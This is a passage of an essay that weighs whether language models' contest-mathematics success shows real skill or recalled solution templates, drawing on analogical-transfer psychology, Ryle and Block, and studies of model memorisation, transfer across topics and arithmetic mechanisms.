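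Nearly everyone could fill in the slots when prompted. In one experiment, students memorised the general's story and two irrelevant ones. Of the 12 who were then told that one of the stories might help, but not which, 11 solved the puzzle. Only 3 of the 15 who received no hint solved it, and 2 of those 3 said they hadn't thought of using the stories. The two groups remembered the general's story about equally well, so memory doesn't explain the difference. Novick and Holyoak (1991) reason that if people do better with a hint in such experiments, then retrieval is an important part of transfer and is hard for them to do on their own.

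Later studies found the same pattern. Pedone et al. (2001) summarise the results as about 10% success with no story, about 30% with a story from a very different setting, and roughly another 50% after a hint.

In another experiment, Gick and Holyoak left the general's solution out of the story and asked students to find one. Of the 22 who thought of dividing the army, 9 (41%) then divided the rays, compared with 76% of students in an earlier experiment who had read the solution. Both groups were told to use the story. The comparison is imperfect because the students' own solutions were often incomplete and mixed in with other proposals, but it doesn't support the idea that inventing a method makes it easier to use.

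Comparing two analogous examples is now the best-established way to get people to transfer a solution, according to Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), because it makes the shared structure easier to see. Gick and Holyoak's *Schema Induction and Analogical Transfer* (1983) examined whether people would form a general schema from one story or from several. FORRT's *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the 1983 work, which succeeded. A coach who sets ten invariance problems in a row gives students many chances to compare analogous examples.

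These experiments used university students rather than medallists, and most of the evidence comes from a single puzzle whose solution depends on one idea. Gick and Holyoak warned against assuming the results would hold for problems with many steps. But if students can memorise a solution and fail to use it minutes later, unprompted transfer is a high standard to set for models before crediting them with any skill.

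The same results also count against the parity argument. Twelve of the students without a hint had the right template in memory but didn't solve the puzzle, so a stored template isn't enough for skill. The solver also has to think of it at the right time. A defender can reply that the cues for recalling a template are part of what a skilled person has stored. Skill would then be a stock of templates with good cues. This claim is more plausible than the original but harder to establish for a model, because a list of the methods in its training data is weak evidence of what will prompt it to recall them.

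### When a familiar method gets in the way

People also think of templates when they shouldn't. The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated this in 1942 with puzzles about water jars. The solver must measure out a given amount of water using three unmarked jars of known sizes, A, B and C, and an unlimited supply of water. Suppose the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. You fill B, then use it to fill A once and C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave people several puzzles in a row that B − A − 2C solves, followed by puzzles with an easier solution.

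| A | B | C | Target | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Both methods work in the middle row because 49 = 2 × 23 + 3. Whenever B = 2A + C,

$$B - A - 2C = (2A + C) - A - 2C = A - C.$$

Someone who uses the long method in the middle row gets the right answer, but has probably stopped looking for a simpler one. In the last row the long method gives 42, while filling A and pouring off C gives the required 25. For anyone relying on B − A − 2C, the change from the middle row to the last is a hard perturbation. Most of the people Luchins had trained on the long method used it on puzzles like the middle one, and many then got stuck on the last, which people without that training usually found easy.

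A single misleading story can have a similar effect. In one version of the fortress story, Gick and Holyoak had the general dig a tunnel under the mines, and the medical equivalent is to operate, which the puzzle rules out. Eight of the ten students who read this version suggested operating, compared with 43% in the other groups. Even a helpful story narrowed people's thinking. In a larger experiment, 28% of students with no story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive to the rays, but only 2% of those who had read about the converging army did.

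A familiar solution can keep even experts from finding a better one. In 2008, the psychologists Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet studied chess players in positions that had both a familiar winning sequence and a shorter, less familiar one. Strong players often found the familiar win and missed the shorter one, though they could find it when the researchers changed the position so that the familiar sequence no longer worked. The players said they were looking for something better, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. With the familiar win available, experts performed about as well as players three standard deviations below them in skill.

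The best players were the least likely to be distracted by familiar sequences. This is hard to explain if skill is only a matter of how many patterns a player has stored, since the best players presumably have the most sequences to distract them. Perhaps they had also stored the rarer pattern, which would fit the template view. They may instead have learned to distrust the first idea that comes to mind.

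Models also misapply familiar methods to altered problems. When a chess expert overlooks the shorter win, we conclude that she relied on a pattern in that position, not that she can't play chess. It is fair to conclude the same about a model, though sceptics often take such errors as proof that it is only recalling. But a contestant who fell for every altered problem would lose much of her credit, and so should a model that did.

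### Whether the size of the store matters

The harder part of the parity argument is the claim that models do the same thing as people. Chess researchers estimate that a master knows tens of thousands of patterns. No comparable figure exists for a language model, though the 750,000 practice variants made for Olmo 3 suggest the scale.

One reply is that the quantity of practice changes only what we can infer from the performance. Imagine two students who give the same correct proof using the pigeonhole principle, one after practising on 200 problems and the other after 20,000. No examiner would give the second student a lower mark or say that she hadn't used the principle. We would be less confident about how she would do on an unfamiliar topic, because the problem was more likely to resemble one she had practised. The two students' results on that topic could differ widely, as they did for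 the two imaginary solvers who tied at 80% and then scored 10% and 70% on new problems. Chollet's definitions support this reply, because he takes experience into account when measuring intelligence but not when measuring skill. Someone can therefore accept both his whole account and the parity argument about skill.

Opponents reply that a large enough store of templates changes the performance itself. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a list of all sensible conversations up to some length. It might talk as well as a person, but Block argued that its replies would show only the intelligence of the people who wrote the list. A mathematical version would store a full solution to every problem that might appear in a contest. On this view, we admire a contestant for the work of connecting a template to the problem, such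 as seeing that an army on mined roads is like rays in healthy tissue. The more templates a solver has, the more closely one is likely to match the problem and the less of that work remains, so a medal won with ten million templates would be a different achievement from one won with a thousand.

Block's machine is a good reason not to equate performance with intelligence, but it isn't much like a solver with templates. In the earlier problem, a solver counts the integers from 1 to N that are divisible by a or b. A list of answers for every N up to 1,000 and every pair of different divisors up to 50 would need 1,225,000 entries. A single template, corrected to use the least common multiple, covers all of these cases and every larger one. A solver with the template still has to recognise the problem, pick out the numbers and calculate. A solver's store becomes more like Block's list only when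 it grows by adding answers rather than methods.

A larger store of templates can also make the right one harder to find. In Gick and Holyoak's experiments, 43% of students solved the ray puzzle without a hint when they had memorised only the general's story, compared with 20% when they had also memorised two irrelevant stories. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and a model may search its memory very differently from a student. Even so, we can't assume that having millions of templates removes the need to choose among them.

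The size of the store matters mainly because it affects how close the nearest template is to the problem. If a model has stored a near copy of the problem, the critics are right that it did little of the work we would credit in a contestant. If the nearest template is as different from the problem as the general's story is from the doctor's, the model had to do that work itself, however many other templates it had. This can vary between problems in the same contest, so judging the medal as a whole may be too coarse.

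Even where the parity argument succeeds, it supports only part of what people usually mean by credit. A university admits an IMO medallist mainly because it expects her to do well in mathematics she hasn't studied yet. Tao doubts that the same inference works for AI tools, and the parity argument doesn't resolve his doubt, because it concerns only how a model solved the problems it was given.

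## The view that skill lies in choosing and adapting templates

Calling someone skilled at mathematics implies that they can solve more than the problems they have already done. People who hold the middle view therefore define mathematical skill as the reliable ability, over a range of problems, to choose a suitable template or technique, check that it applies, adapt it where it doesn't quite fit and combine it with others. They agree with defenders of the parity argument that learning templates doesn't disqualify anyone from being skilled, and with sceptics that knowing many templates isn't enough. By this definition, the students who had memorised the story of the general and his fortress but couldn't solve the ray puzzle knew the template but lacked the skill to use it.

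### Skill as a disposition

Skill in this sense is a disposition, which is a fact about what someone would do in various circumstances, whether or not they ever arise. In the classic account, *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) described two boys who give the same correct answer to a multiplication problem, one by working it out and the other by rote while thinking about cricket. On Ryle's account, we find the difference between the boys by looking at what else each can do, not by looking for a hidden mental event that accompanied only one of the answers.

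Ryle's best example is a soldier who hits the bull's-eye. If he hit it through skill, he can hit it or come close again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves, or at least his next few shots will get closer. He can probably also tell the man beside him how much to allow for the wind. Ryle thought that a modest amount of such evidence is usually enough to tell skill from luck. In the counting example, correctly answering 60 for the integers divisible by 2 or 5 is like hitting the bull's-eye once, and the questions about 3 or 7, 4 or 6 and the four letters test whether the solver can adjust when the conditions change.

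Ryle separated intelligent capacities from habits. Someone acting from habit repeats what they did before, whereas someone exercising an intelligent capacity learns from each attempt and does the next one differently. He held that habits come from drill and intelligent capacities from training, but he accepted that training includes plenty of drill, so a contestant who has done a hundred invariance exercises isn't necessarily acting from habit. He also described a person arguing a case, who goes through a few trite stages by rote but has to build most of the argument afresh because the objections and the evidence are new. A good olympiad proof often has a similar mix, with a few routine steps and an argument built mostly for the problem at hand.

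A skilled person also doesn't have to be able to state the rules. A boy who can no longer state the rules of chess still knows how to play if he makes legal moves and protests at illegal ones. Kambhampati doubts that a language model's written steps show how it reached its answer, but Ryle's evidence can still be used to judge a model because it comes from further performances rather than from those steps.

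The requirement to keep learning fits models less well. A language model can drop a failed approach within one long attempt, but it may repeat the mistake in a new session because its parameters ordinarily stay fixed during use. Under a strict reading of Ryle's distinction, it would be learning during each attempt but acting from habit from one attempt to the next. But a chess master who lost the ability to form new memories would still be a skilled player the next day, so it seems better to treat continued learning as a separate ability (the one Chollet wants to measure) and base the claim of skill on range.

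### When a model has a capability

Philosophers have recently proposed a similar definition of capability for machine-learning models. On their definition, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They use "directed at" where we would say a person is "trying", which avoids assuming that a model has intentions. As a practical test, they suggest checking that the output changes when the question changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same when only the wording changes.

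Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it hasn't added the numbers. Changing 23 to 24 shows this, because the model still outputs 57.

The same test distinguishes the solvers in the counting example. When asked how many integers from 1 to 1000 are divisible by 2 or 5, a solver that only remembers the earlier answer may still give 60, when the right answer is 600. It wasn't counting in either case, so under this proposal an evaluator discards both answers. The solver with the uncorrected template changes its answer when the numbers change, but not when only the story does. It is counting, so its answer of 37 instead of 33 to the 4-or-6 question is a failed attempt. The evaluator judges the model on the attempts that remain, and should be wary if there are few of them.

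The phrase "under some set of conditions" is there because models do much better with some instructions than with others. A model that fails when told to answer at once but succeeds when it can write out its working has the capability. In mathematics, though, there must be limits on which instructions are allowed. A solver who would never have thought of inclusion–exclusion gets the four-letters problem right when told to use it. If choosing the method is part of the skill, whoever wrote that instruction exercised some of it. Holders of the middle view therefore have to rule out hints about the method while allowing general advice such as "check every step". The general hints on IMO problems that Google DeepMind gave its system are a borderline case.

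### Imitative and creative reasoning

Researchers in mathematics education draw a similar distinction in students' work. The most relevant version comes from Johan Lithner's *A research framework for creative and imitative reasoning* (2008). His later summary, *Learning Mathematics by Creative or Imitative Reasoning* (2012), describes two main forms of imitation. In memorised reasoning, the student recalls a complete answer, such as the fact that a litre is 1,000 cubic centimetres. In algorithmic reasoning, the student recalls a procedure and applies it to the given numbers, much as a solver fills in a template.

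Reasoning is creative, in his sense, if it meets three conditions. The line of reasoning must be new to the student, or one she has forgotten and recreates. She must have arguments for why her approach should work or did work. Those arguments must rest on the mathematical properties that matter to the question, rather than on how the question looks.

Students often fail to meet the last condition. Lithner mentions those who see a quadratic expression and set it equal to zero, although the task asks for its maximum. With 6x − x² − 5, for instance, this gives x = 1 and x = 5, but the maximum is 4, at x = 3. The student carried out the procedure correctly but didn't check whether it applied to the task.

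Lithner sets a modest standard for creativity, since the solution needn't be new to anyone but the solver and creative reasoning normally contains imitative parts. He doesn't object to rote learning, only to letting it dominate. He remarks that it would be fairly easy to teach seven-year-olds to differentiate simple polynomials, which would earn them marks in an upper secondary exam without any understanding of what a derivative is. He also reports that, in the mainly Swedish studies he draws on, students can solve most practice and test tasks by algorithmic reasoning alone. Olympiad setters try to avoid such tasks, so this finding doesn't automatically apply to contests, but it does illustrate how an exam can be hard for most people without requiring much choice between methods.

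In one experiment by Lithner's team, students saw a row of squares made from matchsticks. One group received the formula y = 3x + 1 for the number of matches in x squares, and the other had to work out for themselves how many matches six squares need. A week later both groups took the same test. In a preliminary analysis, the students who hadn't received formulas got more answers right and answered faster. Bergqvist and Norqvist (2022), in *Creative and algorithmic reasoning*, describe earlier research as pointing the same way. Gick and Holyoak found no such benefit when they had students invent the general's plan, but many of those students invented only part of it, whereas Lithner's team designed its tasks to lead students to a full method. Having to construct a method probably helps only the students who succeed.

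Creative reasoning has to be new to the person doing it, so nobody can recognise it from the written answer alone. Lithner's example is counting the outfits that can be made from three pairs of trousers and four shirts. This may be a real problem for a child in grade 3 and a routine task for one in grade 7, though both may write 3 × 4 = 12. To classify the answer, a teacher has to know what the child has met before. Outsiders usually can't know this about a commercial language model whose training data is secret.

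### Whether history matters if the range is the same

Lithner classifies a solution partly by the solver's history, while Ryle would look only at what the solver can do. They will usually agree, since someone who has merely memorised a solution tends to fail on the next variation. But they would disagree about someone who had memorised a solution and could still solve every variation.

Ned Block designed his lookup machine for this case. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, he limits each conversation to an hour of typing. At every turn, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin the way the current one has, picks one at random and prints its next sentence. It can respond sensibly to anything within the hour. Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He thinks this rules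 out a kind of definition of intelligence that he attributes to Ryle, among others.

Block excludes certain processes from counting as intelligent, but he doesn't require an intelligent system to work like a human being. His argument therefore gives no reason to deny skill to a model merely because it finds proofs differently from a person.

He also describes a man called Jones who plays two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius by copying each one's moves against the other. Ryle can easily answer this case, because Jones would stop playing well if one of the grandmasters left. The lookup machine is a harder case because it has no such weakness within its hour.

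The philosophers who define capability for models take the opposite view, at least in the extreme case. They discuss a man who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If he has memorised the particular vases in the test, his success is no evidence that he can detect forgeries. But if he had memorised every Ming vase in existence, they think he could fairly be said to detect forgeries, by an unusual method.

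Both verdicts seem right because they are about different things. The man can do the job, but his way of doing it takes little intelligence. The case is still awkward for the middle view. A complete table of solutions would solve every problem without choosing or adapting anything, so strictly by the definition it would have no skill. Holders of the view can accept that, or they can say that choosing and adapting are just the only way a limited solver can handle a wide range of problems. The second answer is easier to defend, and it still lets a solver's history count as evidence of how it will do on problems further from its stored solutions. If two solvers had the same range, their histories would make no difference to any prediction.

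### Why a table of answers runs out

Block's machine couldn't be built with ordinary matter. He starts from an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words and supposes, arbitrarily, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. A conversation of 100 such sentences then allows (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possibilities, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that he is attacking a definition of intelligence, so the machine only needs to be logically possible. That is a fair reply for his purpose, but the fact that no actual solver can work this way matters a great deal when predicting how one will do.

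A list runs out quickly in elementary arithmetic too. The one for the counting questions, with over a million entries, stopped at N = 1,000 and divisors of 50. If a list covers a share $c$ of the questions and an examiner draws $k$ of them at random, the chance that it contains all the answers is about

$$c^k.$$

Even a list of answers that covered half the questions would include all ten of a random set only about once in a thousand tries. Success on questions drawn at random from a wide range is therefore strong evidence of a method.

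The same reasoning counts against storing whole solutions to harder problems. Suppose a proof takes five steps and each step uses one of 30 techniques. That gives 30⁵ = 24.3 million possible sequences, and ten steps give about 590 trillion. Most are useless, but a solver who stored a template for each useful one might still need an enormous number. A solver who could combine techniques would need only those 30, but would have to find a good sequence without trying them all. Block quotes the artificial intelligence pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as saying that the task of intelligence is to avert this explosion of search. He objects to adding their condition to a definition of intelligence, since people may only postpone the explosion. Postponing it long enough seems to describe what a contestant does in four and a half hours.

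A sceptic may answer that choosing a technique is just applying another template, one that matches cues to techniques. If every choice needed a stored rule, and choosing that rule needed another, nobody could ever begin. Ryle avoids this regress by denying that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule and then carrying it out. A good solver is engaged in a single activity, and choosing well is part of how she does it well. Stored cues can still guide many of her choices, and the evidence of her skill is still whether she chooses well on new problems.

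A bigger weakness in the counting argument is that contests don't draw their problems at random. Committees pick attractive problems that people can solve in a few hours using only school mathematics, so the problems that might plausibly appear are a tiny and rather predictable part of all possible problems. Block made a similar point about conversation, suggesting that a machine might do as well as most people with a fairly small store of recorded exchanges and a bag of tricks. A sceptic can say the same about olympiads without supposing that anyone has stored an impossibly large table.

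### How wide the range must be

The choice of range can decide the result. The template that multiplies the two divisors instead of taking their least common multiple gets every question right if an examiner always uses two different primes. If another examiner picks the divisors at random from a large range, only about 61% of pairs share no factor (the exact limit is 6/π²), so with N large enough the template fails on roughly two questions in five. Both examiners could say they had tested whether the solver can count the integers divisible by either of two numbers.

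The first examiner could have changed the numbers and the story thousands of times without learning whether the solver can choose a method, because every change would have been a simple perturbation, one that leaves the familiar method working. A set of problems meant to test that choice has to include some on which the familiar method fails.

No mathematician is skilled in all of mathematics, and plenty of medallists dread geometry, so skill can't require a range without gaps. Some philosophers of model capability suggest matching the test to the setting in which people will use the model. This works well for a model that marks homework, but less well for one used in research, where nobody can list the problems in advance. An evaluator can still specify the range and the test before seeing any results, so that neither side can change them afterwards.

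### Where the three views part

People who hold the middle view should expect to find different things than people who hold either of the other two. This makes the view more useful than general advice to look more closely.

| Question | Sceptics expect | Defenders of parity expect | Holders of the middle view expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do learned methods carry over to unlike problems? | Seldom, with success falling quickly as problems get further from the training data | About as unevenly as in people, and more often after a hint | In some solvers and not in others, even among those with equal contest scores |
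| Does the solver notice when a method doesn't fit? | Rarely; it applies the method anyway and presents the result with confidence | Often, with lapses like those of well-trained people | The solvers that notice will be the ones whose methods carry over |
| Does contest success predict research success? | Poorly | Fairly well, wherever research reuses known methods | Only alongside evidence of choosing and adapting, and less well where research needs a new technique |

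These expectations don't strictly follow from either view. Tao could accept that a model's methods carry over widely and still call it clever rather than intelligent, and defenders of parity could be wrong about research without giving up their argument. Still, a sceptic who thinks templates explain the medals should be surprised by a model that regularly solves problems unlike any in its training data. A defender of parity should be troubled if models overlook unmet conditions for using a template far more often than contestants with the same scores do.

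The middle view treats selecting, checking, adapting and combining templates as parts of one ability. Its weakest point is the assumed link between noticing a misapplied method and carrying methods over to dissimilar problems. If models that catch such errors do no better on dissimilar problems than models that don't, these are separate abilities, and measuring each one would be more useful than arguing about which counts as skill.

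On the middle view, contest results predict success in some kinds of research better than in others. A solver that chooses and adapts templates well should do well on open problems that can be solved by combining known techniques in an unfamiliar way. Contest results are much weaker evidence about problems that need a technique nobody has yet, or about deciding which problem is worth working on, since contestants are given their problems and know that each one has a solution.

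## Evidence on whether learned methods carry over to new problems

Specific recall and technique predict different results in at least four kinds of test.

| Test | If the solver relies on specific recall | If the solver has learned a technique |
|---|---|---|
| Change the numbers in a problem | Success drops sharply, and the old answer may reappear | Success stays about the same unless the arithmetic gets harder |
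| Train on the same method in a different topic | Little or no gain | A clear gain, even though the problems look different |
| Trace which training documents shaped an answer | Documents with that problem or its answer matter most | Documents showing the method matter most, and the same ones matter for many problems |
| Examine the model's internal workings | The answer depends on components that also serve to recite training text | The answer depends on components that many different problems share |

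A solution template should still work when a problem's numbers change, but practice with it may not help in another topic, so changing the topic is a more informative test than changing the numbers.

### New numbers and new wording

Google researchers built Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical web pages and papers. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes three checks for memorization on the MATH benchmark. In one, the researchers searched the mathematical web pages used in training for 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter version got right most consistently, and read the 250 closest passages. None contained any of the problems. In another, they discarded the model's solutions that closely resembled the reference solutions, and its accuracy held up on the rest.

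The remaining check used 20 problems that the model had answered correctly, with either the wording or the numbers changed. The model was not clearly more accurate on the originals. Choosing problems it had already got right should have favoured the originals slightly, so the result is a little stronger than it looks. But 20 problems is a small sample, and all the changes were simple ones that a solver using recalled templates should also handle. MATH-Perturb, a later benchmark, added changes that make the original method fail.

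Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, inserted irrelevant sentences into the grade-school problems of GSM8K. Sentences without numbers did little harm at first. A single irrelevant sentence containing a number lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 94.1% to 84.5%, but lowered that of OpenAI's o3 only from 97.4% to 95.7%. When irrelevant sentences outnumbered the original ones two to one, o3 still scored 93.9%, while Gemma 2 2B, a small model, fell from 63.5% to 12.0%. One would expect this if the small models were putting whatever numbers they found into the slots of a template. The extra numbers had much less effect on the stronger models, although they still lost a few points.

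Sun and colleagues also deleted the final sentence, which contains the question, and models still got 20% to 40% of the answers right. The researchers take this as a sign of memory or pattern matching. It could be, but the models may also have inferred the question from the remaining text. In the researchers' example, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. Most readers would guess that the missing question is about his profit.

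### Solution templates that never appeared in training

Minerva's developers could search its training data but hadn't designed that data, so they couldn't rule out that it contained similar problems with different numbers. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by training small models from scratch on problems they generated themselves. Their main model was a version of GPT-2, an early language model, with roughly 100 million parameters.

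A typical problem describes how many classrooms each school has and how many backpacks each classroom has, and many of these numbers depend on one another. The sentences come in random order, and the question might be how many backpacks one school has. The solver has to identify the quantities it needs, calculate them in a workable order, and skip the rest. To keep the arithmetic easy, all calculations use remainders after division by 23.

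Ye and colleagues counted two solutions as having the same template if they matched after removing the numbers and names. By that definition, their harder problems had at least 90 trillion templates, far too many for the model to store. They sorted the templates into 23 groups by a fixed rule, trained on 17 groups and tested on the other six, so no test problem shared a template with a training problem. The model got 99% right. It also did well on problems longer than any in its training. In the harder set, the training problems had at most 21 operations, and the longer test problems had 28 to 32.

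The model usually gave the shortest solution, which suggested that it determined what it needed before it began writing. To check this, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read information from the model's internal activity. They found that this activity already encoded which quantities were necessary before the model wrote the first step. It also encoded which other quantities depended on which, although the training solutions never required that. They could also predict some of the model's mistakes from the same activity before it wrote anything.

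This rules out specific recall in that model about as firmly as an experiment can. It is weaker evidence about techniques, because one general procedure solves every problem in the set: find the quantities the answer depends on, put them in order and calculate. A sceptic could call that procedure a single template with many slots. Ye and colleagues don't claim that their results apply directly to large models or harder mathematics.

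### The same method in a different topic

The best evidence on whether methods carry over to a new topic comes from *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues, October 2026). They asked whether a model gains more from practising the same method in a different topic or a different method in the same topic. They took the idea partly from studies of people by Chi and colleagues and by Gick and Holyoak.

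They crossed two topics, probability and combinatorics, with two methods, invariants and double counting, to make four cells, each with 500 problems and worked solutions. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a model on 450 problems from one cell, used the other 50 to check progress during training, and tested the copy on all 500 problems of another cell. Each cell was the held-out target in turn, as the table shows. The last column gives the average advantage of training on the same method, in percentage points.

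| Held-out target | Same method, other topic | Same topic, other method | Advantage of same method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, invariants | Combinatorics, invariants | Probability, double counting | 12.0 |
| Probability, double counting | Combinatorics, double counting | Probability, invariants | 5.6 |
| Combinatorics, invariants | Probability, invariants | Combinatorics, double counting | 19.5 |
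| Combinatorics, double counting | Probability, double counting | Combinatorics, invariants | 6.2 |

Goudarzi and colleagues did this with five models that had not been instruction-trained (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3 8B, DeepSeekMath 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B). They trained each model three times with different random seeds, which set the random parts of training. They then repeated everything with 800 new problems that paired number theory or geometry with either the pigeonhole principle or complement reasoning (counting the unwanted cases and subtracting them from the total).

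With five models and four targets, each design gives 20 comparisons. Practice on the same method led to higher scores in all 40, by an average of 10.8 points in the first design and 14.3 in the second. For example, Llama initially solved 0.8% of the combinatorics problems that use invariants. It solved 25.7% after practising invariants in probability, and 6.4% after practising double counting in combinatorics. Trouble with the answer format can partly explain such low starting scores, but both kinds of practice teach the format, so it shouldn't explain the gap between their results.

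#### Why the rotation matters

Without the rotation, one set of training problems might have given better results simply because its solutions were clearer. Suppose the set on combinatorics with invariants is so well written that it adds 8 points on any target. It then adds 8 points to the same-method advantage in the first row of the table, where it is the same-method set, and subtracts 8 points in the last row, where it is the same-topic set, so the average over the four rows doesn't change.

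More generally, let $u$ stand for how much a training set helps on every target, with P and C for the topics and I and D for the methods. The four rows then contribute

$$(u_{CI}-u_{PD})+(u_{CD}-u_{PI})+(u_{PI}-u_{CD})+(u_{PD}-u_{CI})=0.$$

The difficulty of a target also cancels out, because both copies of the model are scored on the same test. The result still reflects anything specific to the pairing of training set and target, which could be a shared method but also a shared way of phrasing questions.

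The cancellation works only for the average. The advantage was much larger on invariant targets than on double-counting targets, and in the second design it was about 25 points on pigeonhole targets and about 4 on complement targets. Invariants and the pigeonhole principle may carry over better, or their training sets may just have been better. Goudarzi and colleagues point out that we can't tell which from the individual rows.

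#### How far surface resemblance could explain it

Goudarzi and colleagues measured how closely each target problem resembled its nearest neighbour in each training set, using shared words and a model that represents texts as points in space. By both measures, the same-topic problems were closer on average, but the same-method sets still produced better results, which suggests that the models weren't matching problems by their wording. The similarity gap was wide in the second design (0.73 for the same topic and 0.54 for the same method on the spatial measure, where 1 is a perfect match), yet the same-method sets had a larger advantage there than in the first design.

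Combinatorics with invariants is the one exception. Slightly more of its problems had their nearest neighbour in the same-method set (53%) than in the same-topic set (47%), and this target showed the largest advantage in the first design, so resemblance may have helped there. Resemblance can't explain the results for the other three targets, where the same-method set still had the advantage even though more problems had their nearest neighbour in the same-topic set.

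The result also doesn't depend much on how the models were trained. The main runs used a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. When Goudarzi and colleagues updated all the parameters instead, one model failed to train properly, but same-method practice still came out ahead in all 16 comparisons for the other four. In a smaller check with one seed, increasing practice from 150 to 450 problems raised the average gain from 9.7 to 13.3 points for same-method practice but left it at about 2 for same-topic practice.

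#### What the models didn't have to do

The models had 4 to 8 billion parameters and mostly stayed weak after training, so the results may not hold for the systems that win medals. Repeating the experiment on those systems would be difficult because their training data almost certainly already includes all these methods in all these topics.

A language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote all the problems, and it may have posed invariant problems in much the same way whatever the topic. Measures of wording could miss that shared structure. Problems within a cell were also very alike, with an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.90. The learned method that carried over may therefore have been closer to a template that fits several topics than to a fully general technique.

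The experiment's most important limit is that it hardly tests whether models can choose the right method. To select problems, the researchers had the same model solve each candidate eight times without telling it which method to use. They kept the problem only if three other models agreed that the solutions used the intended method. This is a sensible way to check the labels, but it also selects problems on which the intended method comes naturally. And a model that has just been trained only on invariants, and is then tested only on invariant problems, never has to decide which method to use. Its training works rather like the hint that helped students solve the ray puzzle. The experiment is still good evidence that models can learn something more general than a topic-bound template.

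Training on the wrong method lowered Qwen's average score by 6.3 points in the first design and by 11.7 in the second. Its score on geometry problems that call for the pigeonhole principle fell from 65.5% to 36.7% after training on geometry problems that call for complement reasoning. The model may have applied the method it was trained on where it didn't fit. Practice on Luchins's water jars had a similar effect on people. But Goudarzi and colleagues didn't examine why the scores fell, so the model may have lost ability for some other reason.

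### Tracing answers to training documents

Ruis and colleagues almost never found the answer to a mathematical question among the documents that most influenced the model's response. Their method estimates how much the probability of the response would change if a document had more or less weight in training. As a check, they removed the most influential documents from a smaller training set and retrained. Accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random.

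For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found documents that contained an answer to one of the steps, but these documents had little influence on the response. By contrast, documents explaining how to calculate the slope of a line were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

A document that helped with slopes was no more likely than others to help with two-step arithmetic. The study is evidence for templates over specific recall, but not for a technique that works across problem types. Computer code was unusually influential for all the mathematical tasks, which is the closest the study comes to evidence of such a technique.

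Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might instead have relied on rare documents that their search missed, since it covered only a sample of the pretraining data. They think this is unlikely for such easy arithmetic, and the slope documents do look relevant. They also did not consider fine-tuning.

Researchers later looked for training material that helps with more than one task. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports on models first trained on sequences generated by simple algorithms. Certain kinds of sequence improved certain reasoning abilities, so the benefit carried over to other tasks, but selectively.

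### How models do arithmetic

Arithmetic is a good place to look inside a model because its general methods are well understood. Column subtraction, which children learn in school, works for numbers of any length, whereas a model that had memorized sums would store individual answers. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four language models and found that they relied on neither a general procedure nor memorized answers, but on a different mechanism.

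The researchers mainly studied Llama 3 8B, using short prompts such as "226 − 68 =" that the model had to complete without writing out any working. They replaced parts of the model's internal activity with activity from a different problem and recorded which replacements changed the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5% of that layer's neurons, mattered much for any one operation. A neuron here is a unit that becomes more or less active depending on the input and can then raise the score of certain outputs.

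Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active in subtractions whose result lay between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when the first number was even, or when a number fell in a certain range. Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one rule raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another those ending in 8, and a third those that leave remainder 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, the answer to 226 − 68, meets all three conditions. In the real model, each neuron adds a little to the scores of many numbers, and the model outputs the number with the highest total.

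Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91% of the important neurons to a recognisable type of rule. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95%, on the sums to which that rule applied, and by less on other sums. The model's ordinary mistakes happened because the applicable rules didn't raise the right answer's score enough, not because too few rules applied.

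Sceptics can reasonably cite this finding as support, because the model has no procedure guaranteed to work, only a large collection of memorized rules that together usually produce the right answer. This looks like a small-scale example of what Tao calls "general cleverness".

Defenders of the parity argument can also cite this evidence. The model combines the same rules to handle many different sums, rather than looking up stored ones. People also use such rules, for instance when they check a result by its last digit and rough size. If skill is a stock of patterns with good cues, as defenders suggest, then a few thousand neurons that each respond to one pattern are close to what skill would look like inside a machine.

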